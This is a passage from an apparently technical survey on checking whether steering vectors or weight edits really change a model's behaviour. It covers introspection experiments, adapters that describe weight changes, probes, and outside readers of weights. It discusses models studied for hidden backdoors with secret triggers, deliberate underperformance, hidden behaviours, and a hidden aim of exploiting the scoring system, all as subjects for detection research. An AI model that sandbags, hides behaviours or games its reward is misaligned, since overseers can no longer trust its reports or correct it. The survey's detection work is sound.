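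A poor judge adds little. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the 95% margin is about 10 points, slightly wider than with the 100 expert labels alone. A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With that version, the 100 labels plus this judge are as informative as about 120 expert labels alone. With a judge whose s and f are both 0.95, they would be as informative as about 380. In Fiedler's biology test, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

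The labelled replies must also resemble the unlabelled ones. Suppose s is 0.9 and f is 0.7 for all questions, and the model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. The judge approves 84% of the easy replies, which is 6 points too few, and 60% of the hard ones, which is 10 points too many. Adding the 6 points missing from the easy replies to the 60% for the hard ones gives 66%, when the true figure is 50%. The formula with s and f gives the right answer here, and Lee and colleagues recommend it partly for this reason. But it assumes that the judge is as good at spotting mistakes in hard replies as in easy ones, which is unlikely for research plans.

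Experts shouldn't choose suspicious-looking replies to label either, because the judge's errors on those may not be typical. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't affect which replies are labeled, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that allow them to.

For research plans, the labels should come from completed experiments. The specialists who did no better than chance at predicting research results still tended to agree with each other. If the developer used their opinions as labels, prediction-powered inference would estimate how often the steered model agrees with specialists, and the narrow margin of error would make that estimate look like a reliable measure of how often the model is right.

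## Asking a steered model whether it was changed

Because expert labels are scarce and judges can be persuaded, the developer might ask the steered model whether someone changed it, what they changed, and whether the change fixed the behaviour. The developer added the steering vector and knows what it was for, so only the third answer would give them new information. But nearly all the experiments have studied whether a model can detect that it was changed (detection) and whether it can say what changed (identification). These are easier to study because the researcher knows which trials included a vector and can score the model's answers.

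### Injecting a concept

The standard experiment is called concept injection. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced it and ran it on Anthropic's Claude models. It has four steps:

1. Choose a word, such as "bread". Record the model's activation just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average activation for other words. The difference is the concept vector.
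2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another model grade the reply. A success must be coherent, say that there was an injected thought, and name the right concept, in that order.

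The order matters because a model steered towards bread will soon start writing about bread. It could then infer the steering from its own reply, as any reader could.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Both Opus models are now well out of date, so current models may have different rates.

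Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might have claimed to detect a thought only because that gave it an opening to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, so another version of the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%. Random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials.

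Most injections still did not lead to a correct report. With the "ocean" vector, one reply denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Correct reports also depended on telling the model about the experiment. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the vectors raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

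### A signal that fades before the answer

A model's answer can leave out information that its activations contain. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers added a concept vector only while the model processed an opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model about an injection. The text of the exchange was the same on every trial, so the only evidence of the vector was in the stored activations.

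With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an added document that explained how earlier activations can influence later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The logit lens showed where the information went. It converts an intermediate layer's activation into next-token probabilities as if the activation came from the last layer. The injection began to make "yes" more likely around layer 48 of 64. Its effect peaked around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last two or three.

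No single prompt works for every model. The same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model gave false alarms on 97% of control trials. A developer would therefore have to test each prompt on trials with known answers before relying on it.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, propose an explanation for both the detection and its suppression, based mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that breaks the activity of each MLP into separate features. Some features in later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards "No" by default. Features in the layers just after the injection, called evidence carriers, respond to disturbances in many different directions and suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model can say yes. When they set the gates back to the values they have without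 an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

This mechanism was largely missing before chat training. In another family of models, the ability to tell injection trials from controls appeared with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Chat training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

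### Detecting a change without identifying it

A model can detect that it was changed without correctly identifying the change. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B could detect and name 821 injected concepts. At the best layer for each model, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama detected 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Qwen's wrong guess was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

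If the models could identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on what was injected, and that models name the right concept mostly because the steering makes them more likely to write that word. In support of this, stopping the steering before the reply barely changed detection but greatly reduced mentions of the right concept when the injection was in a later layer.

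Steered models also made claims that could not be true. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its answers. When steered at many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had.

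Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more evidence that their model could tell which concept a vector represented when they removed the vector and then asked the model to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts. The activations at layer 62 pointed to the right number in 99.7% of trials for "programming" and 0.2% for "bread". However, they pointed to "programming" in 43% of trials overall. Lederman and Mahowald object that a vector's effects can persist and influence such a choice without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

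A tendency such as siding with mistaken users is probably harder for a model to identify than a concept such as bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector taken from a model that narrow training had made broadly harmful. On average, it raised "yes" answers to questions about an injection by 2.0 percentage points, but it raised them by 16.6 points on questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They also had the harmful model process the opening exchange, which is closer to a model edit and raised "yes" answers about an injection by only 0.8 points. They don't count either result as detection, although the harmful vector had a large effect with one of the prompts.

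### What a yes or a no is worth

Suppose a model detects 40% of injections and gives false alarms on 1% of control trials, roughly as the Qwen model did with the explanatory document. An auditor who doesn't know whether someone added a vector can update the odds with Bayes' rule:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | vector) / P(answer | no vector)

A yes multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.01, or 40. A no multiplies them by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.6.

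| Probability of a vector before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 6% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 85% |

A yes is strong evidence that a vector is present, but a no is only weak evidence that none is. Asking again may not help. If the model had a 40% chance of detecting any vector each time it was asked, and its answers were independent, five noes would multiply the odds that a vector is present by about 0.08. If it instead always detected 40% of vectors and never detected the others, five noes would multiply the odds by about 0.6, the same as a single no. The second case may be closer to reality, because Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected the vector for "trees" 97% of the time and the vector for "monuments" 0% of the time.

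The value of a yes also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure. Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If the model detects 20% of changes, a yes might then multiply the odds that it was changed by only 7. Making the model readier to say yes can also increase false alarms. At the rates measured after removing the refusal direction from Gemma, a yes multiplies the odds by about 9 and a no by about 0.4.

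None of this helps the developer, who knows that the vector is there. To learn whether it worked, they need a different ratio:

P(model says the behaviour is fixed | it is) / P(model says the behaviour is fixed | it isn't)

A model might detect a steering vector 40% of the time whether the vector works or fails. Detection would then leave the odds that the vector worked unchanged. The concept-injection experiments don't measure the ratio between these two detection rates, because injecting "bread" isn't meant to fix anything.

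### When a prompt alone produces a yes

Researchers also disagree about what a "yes" shows. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions that an experiment must meet to show introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second, the report must come from second-order computation, meaning a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing has been disturbed".

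Privileged access isn't enough for introspection. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is longer than some threshold could detect steering reliably, but it wouldn't be introspecting any more than a thermostat does. A model also uses its internal states when it classifies the sentiment of a review, which people don't call introspection.

Singh and colleagues first examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, and found that these experiments failed the condition of privileged access. In one, the labels reflected how strongly a model favored a known fact over a contradictory claim in its prompt. A simple classifier that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. In another, the labels corresponded to whether a sentence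 described something unethical. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentence's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

Concept injection satisfies privileged access because the vector appears nowhere in the prompt. But every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model that detects only that something is odd will score just as well as one that detects the injection. Singh and colleagues separated these two cases with a third condition, which they call "gaslight". They added no vector, but began the prompt with text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it.

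When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection on 0% of ordinary control trials, 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt. An "injection" answer is therefore stronger evidence of the prompt than of an injected vector. Lindsey's result also held in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, and both models likewise reported an injection when given the prompt instead.

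The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama detected that something had happened on most injection trials, but it split its answers almost evenly between the two explanations. With the other wording, it did no better than chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen3 mostly answered "nothing". Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything unusual could explain these reports. This matters for the sycophancy vector because a user who pushes an opinion hard also makes the prompt unusual.

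### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the original result can argue that Lindsey never claimed so much. Lindsey lists second-order representation among the criteria for introspection but offers only indirect evidence for it, and suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. Singh and colleagues agree that they are challenging the stronger reading of the result. They don't claim that models lack introspection, or that passing their test would prove that a model has it.

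Another reply is that confusing two sources is different from having no access to either. The obsessive prompt also changes the activations, so a model might read its internal state correctly but be wrong about the cause. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues make this point, and Singh and colleagues grant that a real internal monitor could have this limitation. Llama's answers give this reply some support. It answered "nothing" on 55% of trials with the obsessive prompt, even though it could read the text, so its mistakes may come partly from a poor understanding of the task.

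Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models, which Lindsey had tested in a related experiment. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and injected a vector for an unrelated word at the same tokens. Opus 4.1 could often repeat the sentence exactly when asked to, and name the injected word when asked what it was thinking about. This shows that the model didn't simply merge the word with the text, but it never had to say where the word came from.

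Singh and colleagues added concepts at the layer where each model's detection was most accurate, which for Llama 70B was layer 2 of 80. A concept added that early may be hard to distinguish from an extra word in the prompt. They also tried later layers but found detection less accurate there.

When judging a steering vector, what triggers the model's report matters more than the second-order question. Even the mechanism that Macar and colleagues found is a form of anomaly detection, and a vector that fails can disturb the activations as much as one that works, so it could also trigger a report.

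### Training a model to detect steering

Fine-tuning can teach models to detect steering much more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 other concepts. The training examples included concept injections, random vectors, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and trials with no vector. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false alarms.

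The trained models couldn't detect every kind of steering vector. When Rivera and Africa gave Gemma 2 9B vectors of equal length built by other methods, it detected about 90% or more of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% of those built with principal component analysis, which pointed in other directions. A developer who builds a sycophancy vector in a new way could therefore get a confident but incorrect "no" from a model with an excellent test score.

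Detecting the steering also didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

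The training had other side effects. Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests when nobody was steering it, up from 1%, and Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A weaker version of the training recovered some of Gemma's lost ability without reducing detection. Still, a developer who trains a model to report on steering has made a second intervention that also needs checking. (Other researchers train models to describe changes to their weights.)

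### The altered model writes the report

A steering vector can change what a model says about its behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Suppose a developer tries to reduce flattery with a vector built from the difference between frank and evasive replies. When asked whether it still flatters people, the steered model might write, "Honestly, I used to agree too easily, and I've stopped." The vector makes frank-sounding sentences like this more likely even if the model still sides with mistaken users.

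An intervention can produce a report without passing through the state the report describes, a problem that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call causal bypassing, as Macar and colleagues explain. Morris and Plunkett consider detection of injected concepts the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. This protection doesn't extend to a vector for honest-sounding speech, which is directly connected to claims of honesty.

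Lindsey showed that a vector can change a model's account of its own intentions. He forced an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to earlier tokens, the model more often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it.

The vector against siding with mistaken users is especially hard to check this way. If the developer asks, "You've stopped siding with mistaken users, haven't you?", the unsteered model wrongly says yes, because it agrees with whatever the user suggests, and a model steered to contradict users wrongly says no. Asking the question the other way round would reverse each model's claim about itself. That would expose the problem, but it wouldn't tell the developer which claim to believe.

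Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the steering vector before asking the model about it, which kept the vector from acting directly on the reply, though its effects on the stored activations remained. An edit can't be separated from the report in this way, because the edited weights also produce the report. The developer could ask the original model instead, but it has never run with the edited weights and could only comment on the edited model's replies. Similarly, if the developer is steering a model to believe that it isn't being tested, the steering can also affect its answer when asked whether it recognised a test.

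A model's reports about its own behaviour are sometimes informative. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and co-authors trained two models to make choices for imaginary people with randomly chosen preferences. The models' later descriptions of how much each factor mattered correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Lindsey cites work in which a model trained to take risks described itself as risk-seeking, even when the training had produced only a steering vector. These results suggest that a model can sometimes describe a new tendency, but they don't show that it can tell a successful correction from a failed one.

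### A fair test of self-reports

The developer can measure how much a self-report is worth on arithmetic questions, where it is easy to see whether the model still sides with mistaken users. The test needs several sham interventions, because different shams rule out different explanations:

| What the model receives | What its answers reveal |
|---|---|
| No vector | The ordinary false-alarm rate |
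| A random vector of equal length | Whether any disturbance produces a yes |
| A vector for frank-sounding speech that leaves sycophancy unchanged | Whether a change of tone is enough |
| A prompt telling it to think independently, with no vector | Whether text alone is enough |
| A vector that reduces sycophancy on arithmetic | How often it reports a real fix |

Rivera and Africa trained their models to answer "no" when steered with random vectors, so random vectors alone would be a poor control for those models.

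One person should randomly assign and apply the conditions, and another, who doesn't know which condition is in use, should ask the questions and score the answers. This blinding matters more than usual here because a sycophantic model's answers may shift toward what the questioner hopes to hear. The questioner should use fixed wording, ask each question in both directions, and ask before the model has written anything that could reveal the steering. Being confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1% requires about 300 control trials with no false alarms.

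Suppose the developer has 100 vectors that reduce sycophancy on arithmetic and 100 that don't, all of similar length. When asked whether its behaviour is fixed, the model outputs "yes" for 70 of the working vectors and 60 of the others. A "yes" multiplies the odds that a vector works by 70/60, which raises the probability from 50% to 54%. With so few vectors, the difference could be due to chance.

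The developer should also show the steered model's ordinary replies to an unsteered copy and ask it to guess which vectors worked. If the copy guesses as well as the steered model does, the self-report adds nothing beyond what the replies already show.

A model's self-reports might be unreliable on research plans even if they prove accurate on arithmetic. The model could correctly report that it no longer changes its answer to match the user's, while its report on whether it now chooses better plans is no better than a guess.

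## Training models to describe a change in their own weights

Researchers can train a model to report on changes to its own weights, and there is some evidence that the model has information about those changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors trained models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it, and the models could then sometimes describe the behaviour when asked. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to the weights is enough to produce this ability.

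Without further training, models' descriptions of changes in their own weights are unreliable. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked altered Qwen3 models about themselves. Fewer than 10% of the descriptions were right, and larger models did no better than small ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) point out in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that the ability is also much weaker when a behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt. A model can also behave as intended but describe itself wrongly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared an earlier and a later stage of training and found that the model did well on a decision task at both stages, but reported on itself accurately only at the later one.

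### How to train a describing adapter

Most of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it contains 131,072. Training a model to describe its own changes then takes four steps:

1. Choose behaviours that are easy to put into words, and write a description bᵢ of each.
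2. For each behaviour, train an adapter Δᵢ that gives it to a copy of the original model M.
3. Train one more adapter, D, so that every altered copy answers the same question q ("How did your behaviour change?") with its own description.
4. Add D to a copy with a change that played no part in the training, and ask q.

In step 3, the training minimises

L(D) = −average over i of log P(bᵢ | q, M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ D)

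where ⊕ means "with this adapter added". Only D changes during this step. Since the question contains no clue about the behaviour, D can do well only by picking up some effect of Δᵢ. For an input x, each layer now computes

output = Wx + BᵢAᵢx + B_D A_D x

where the second term comes from the implanted change and the third from the describing adapter. D never receives the numbers in Δᵢ as input. It works on activations that the change has already altered, so it may have learned to interpret activations rather than weights.

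Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) leave that question open in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They introduced the method, diff interpretation tuning, and used 4,760 small adapters to train and test it. Each adapter made a model bring up a particular topic, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained a describing adapter on 4,660 of these, then asked about the topics of the other 100. A model judge rated the similarity of Qwen3 4B's answers to the actual topics at 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.21 without the describing adapter.

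Later methods keep the basic idea but change what the describer learns from. Shenoy and colleagues used up to eight categories of behaviour, including harmful advice, odd habits and deliberate underperformance, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They also added preference training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each altered model, using the data that produced the change. They record the model's activations just before it replies to prompts from that data and to ordinary prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction v, computed like a steering vector. They train the adapter to keep the activations close to v while the model answers general questions about itself. This alone could make a model that habitually switches to French answer in French, so another part of the objective trains the model to describe the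 habit in plain English. They call the result a stabilized adapter.

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour and then implanted it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for various purposes. They scored how far each one complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, on a scale from 1 to 5, and subtracted the original model's score. They labelled a rise of at least 0.08 but less than 0.6, for example, as "slightly riskier". Their describing adapter also receives Wx and BᵢAᵢx as separate inputs, so it can distinguish the change from the original model.

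In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) retrained a whole copy of the model as a reader and added each change to the reader's weights. They used 8,592 changes that taught a fact and 8,592 that taught a behaviour. A quarter of the training examples were controls with no change or random noise, for which the correct reply was that the model had learned nothing.

### Changes the descriptions miss

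The methods have very different success rates, partly because the tests count success differently:

| Source | Test | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 100 hidden topics | 4.76 out of 5 | Similarity of a single answer |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 56 models trained to hide a behaviour | 59% (next best tool 53%) | Any of ten guesses by an AI investigator using the adapter |
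| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Seven hidden behaviours and one control | 66% (39% for the adapter by Shenoy and colleagues) | Any of five answers to a prompt |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Safer, riskier or unchanged, for new models and new categories | 56.3% for Qwen, 51.9% for Gemma | A single answer |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 behaviours and 100 facts | 16% and 2% | Any of 100 answers |

Three of the five tests give credit if any one of several attempts is right. If each of five answers had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would be right 67% of the time. This scoring is reasonable in an experiment, because the judge knows the true behaviour. But a developer who doesn't know it and gets five different descriptions of an edit may well believe a wrong one.

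The result for side effects is weaker than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would score 48.4% for Qwen and 51.0% for Gemma. A simple classifier trained on the same activations did better than the describing adapter when the models were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage over a classifier, although a classifier can't write a description.

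A describer can also fail completely on changes that look similar to ones it handles well. Goel and colleagues' adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned an invented news story, while an adapter trained on such stories scored 4.22. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the adapter by Shenoy and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time on a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and 0% of the time on one that switched to French entirely. When they implanted the French phrases with different LoRA settings, the adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

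Descriptions often leave out why or when a behaviour occurs. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies. With their adapter, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 known habits, up from 2 without it, but never mentioned the aim. One of the 16 was a habit it had picked up without being trained on it directly. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the secret codes instead of the topics, it got none of the 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that a behaviour may be easier to recover than its trigger because the model only has to produce the behaviour, whereas finding the trigger means working backwards through whatever detects it.

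### Changes that never happened

A describer that misses a change may report a different one instead of reporting nothing. For the model that switched to French, at least 99% of the answers from Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described a behaviour the model didn't have. Across all eight models in Kutsyk and Zieliński's comparison, a model judge classified 59% of that adapter's answers as invented, compared with 29% for their stabilized adapter. Human raters checked the judge's labels and estimated a smaller improvement, with the older adapter producing between 1.3 and 1.7 times as many inventions as the stabilized one.

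Shenoy and colleagues found the same problem, which was especially pronounced when they applied their adapter to the unedited model. Many of the behaviours described in the output came from the adapter's training set. Such inventions are hard to spot because they are specific. Even answers with the right behaviour often included a false trigger, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish.

A single report may be only weak evidence that a model has the behaviour described. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models trained to underperform on purpose, and 33.0% of the answers mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. One such answer therefore multiplies the odds of deliberate underperformance by about 2.1, which would raise a 10% probability to 19%. The answers also tended to mention that the model needed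 a password to perform well, which was true of the adapter's training examples but not of these two models.

The controls in Imprint Reader address invention most directly. The reader's training loss on them fell quickly, but they were easy because the correct reply was nearly always the same. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the reader responds to the particular change it receives. Compared with no change, the loss per token on the correct description was 0.22 lower with the matching change and 0.10 lower with a change made for a different item. So more than 40% of the benefit came from receiving any real change, whatever it contained.

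### What a description can confirm

Descriptions are most useful as leads to unintended changes. In one of Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, a model trained only on false answers to trivia questions had begun to give false answers more generally. With the stabilized adapter, its answers described a tendency to say untrue things. A model judge counted 420 of 500 answers as describing this broader tendency. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels, but a developer could use even a few such answers to decide what to test next.

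There is also some evidence, from one behaviour in one model, that a description can show whether a change took hold. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points in its training and made a stabilized adapter for each. The success rate was at most 8% at the first two points, when the model had learned little or nothing of the habit, and rose above 50% once it had learned it. The training data was the same throughout, so the adapter wasn't just describing the data.

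Other describers have had little chance to learn to tell a change that worked from one that didn't. Chen and colleagues discarded 495 behaviour changes that failed a test of whether they had worked, so their describer was never given a failed one. Shenoy and colleagues kept some models that never showed their intended behaviour when tested, because removing them hardly affected the scores. The "correct" description of those models was the behaviour their training was meant to produce. An adapter trained this way could describe the intended effect of a failed edit and get full marks.

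A developer could also build the correction for siding with mistaken users into the weights instead of using a steering vector. This edit would weaken a behaviour the model already has, whereas most of the implanted changes added one. Shenoy and colleagues found that existing behaviours are harder to bring out. With their adapter, answers named two hidden behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the model acquired them after the adapter was trained, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the model had them all along.

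A description should also get the direction of the change right, but the grading may not check this. Shenoy and colleagues tell the judge to accept "I have issues with response length" as a match for a model that writes very long replies. By that standard, "my tendency to agree with users has changed" would count as correct for an edit that made the model more sycophantic.

Even a precise and accurate description can't show that the edited model's advice on research plans has improved. The model could report "I agree with users less often than before" whether the edit made it contradict only mistaken users or everyone. The description may indicate how many answers changed, but not how many of the changes were corrections.

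Researchers could train a describer to tell these two edits apart on arithmetic, but not on research plans, where they couldn't label the edits. Yoshida and colleagues labelled edits by their measured effects instead of their intended ones, but this still requires someone who can score the behaviour before and after the change.

### Reading the change from outside

All these methods use the edited weights to generate the report. Using an outside reader avoids this. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and list the tokens that the change affected most. A separate language model then read this one-page list and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. Some of the models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. This backdoor made code send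 its requests to the wrong web address.

The outside reader flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the statement said that the new address was intended, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47. This is useful for checking an edit, since the developer mainly wants to know about unintended changes. But the models were very small (270 million parameters), and the reader flagged none of 48 backdoored models whose change came from a LoRA adapter. The reader did better when given a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48.

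In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read a network's raw weights without anything to compare them with. The model detected 94% of one type of backdoor and wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks, but the networks it read had only about 2,000 parameters.

Reading weights this way also requires knowing what ordinary changes look like. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) translated three adapters into lists of words and found that, for every adapter, most of the commands from one household-task game reached the top of some list, so finding the expected words was no evidence of what a particular adapter did. Bulut's page addresses this by showing how many clean fine-tunes affected each word in the same way. Sham edits can provide a similar baseline for a describing adapter.

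### A blind test with a sham edit

The developer trains the real edit on arithmetic conversations in which the model corrects users who are wrong and agrees with those who are right. The sham edit uses the same prompts and number of training steps, but its replies come from the unedited model, so it teaches nothing new about agreeing with users. The developer then rescales the sham edit to match the size of the real one. Random noise would be a weaker control, because a describer can learn to recognise noise.

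A colleague gives the real edit, the sham edit and the unedited model random labels, adds the same describing adapter to each, and asks each one the same 100 questions. None of the questions mentions agreement. A second colleague, who doesn't know which model is which, sorts the answers by what they describe. The results might look like this:

| Description | Real edit | Sham edit | Unedited model |
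|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users less often | 34 | 12 | 11 |
| Agrees with users more often, or direction unclear | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Dismisses evidence that users provide | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Needs a password to answer properly | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Nothing unusual, or something else | 24 | 60 | 59 |

The password is almost certainly made up, since it comes up equally often for all three models. Without the other two columns, the developer might have spent a week looking for it. "Agrees with users less often" also comes up 11 or 12 times for the sham edit and the unedited model, so only the excess over that, in the edited model's 34, is evidence that the edit had the intended kind of effect.

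The third row is the most valuable, because nobody intended that change and the developer can test it. They would first remove the describing adapter, because it also changes the model and could have caused the behaviour. They would then give the edited model arithmetic problems in which the user shows correct working. If the model rejects the working more often than it did before the edit, the edit has done damage that could also affect research plans. If it doesn't, the description was probably wrong, or the habit appears only in other kinds of conversation.

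All 300 answers come from the same three models, so they are weak evidence about whether another training run would give the same result. The developer should train several real and sham edits from different random starting points and have the second colleague pick the model with the real edit from each set of three. Random guessing would be right for five sets in a row about 0.4% of the time.

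## Looking inside the model for evidence that the change took hold

A describing adapter still relies on the changed model to write the report. The developer could instead measure the model's activations directly, using a probe trained to detect when the model is siding with a user. The probe's reading may fall after steering even if the model still tends to side with users, because adding the vector directly changes the activations that the probe measures.

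### A reading that moves by arithmetic

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds up the results, giving a reading of w·h. Suppose a reading above zero means "siding with the user". If the developer adds αv at the layer where the probe reads, the reading becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

For a given text, the second term, α(w·v), is the same at every steered token, and the developer can calculate it without running the model. If w·v is 2 and α is −3, every reading falls by 6, so a reading of +4 becomes −2 whether or not the model's reply changes. The prompts also keep the same ranking, so the new readings add no information.

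If the developer builds the probe and the vector from the same examples, the reading is certain to move the right way. Let Δμ be the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is the usual steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe a family of probes

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Σ measures how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and a smaller λ makes the probe adjust more strongly for that variation. With v = Δμ, the product w·v is proportional to Δμᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which is positive for every λ above zero. Adding the vector therefore always raises the probe's reading, and subtracting it lowers the reading.

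A random vector of equal length is a poor control here. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with w, so it barely moves the reading. The intended vector would look highly specific by comparison only because it points partly along w.

Moving the probe to a later layer helps, though not completely. The vector is still part of the activation further on, because later layers only add to it. If r is the change in what the layers in between contributed, a later probe w′ moves by

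α(w′·v) + w′·r

The developer can subtract the first term. The second shows how the model responded to the vector, so its result wasn't fixed in advance. That response could reflect the tendency or just general disruption. To tell which, the developer can run the steered model on arithmetic and check whether the corrected reading distinguishes replies that still side with mistaken users from those that don't. The labels for training the probe should also come from the model's actual replies, not from the prompts used to build the vector. Even a probe that passed this test would detect only whether the model is deferring to the user. It couldn't detect which research plan is better if the model doesn't know.

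### Directions that read and directions that steer

Wu and colleagues found that a good probe can be a bad steering vector. To see why, suppose one number in the activation reflects both truth and sentence length, and another reflects only length. The best probe for truth subtracts the second from the first to cancel out length. Steering along that direction would also lower the second number, even though it has nothing to do with truth.

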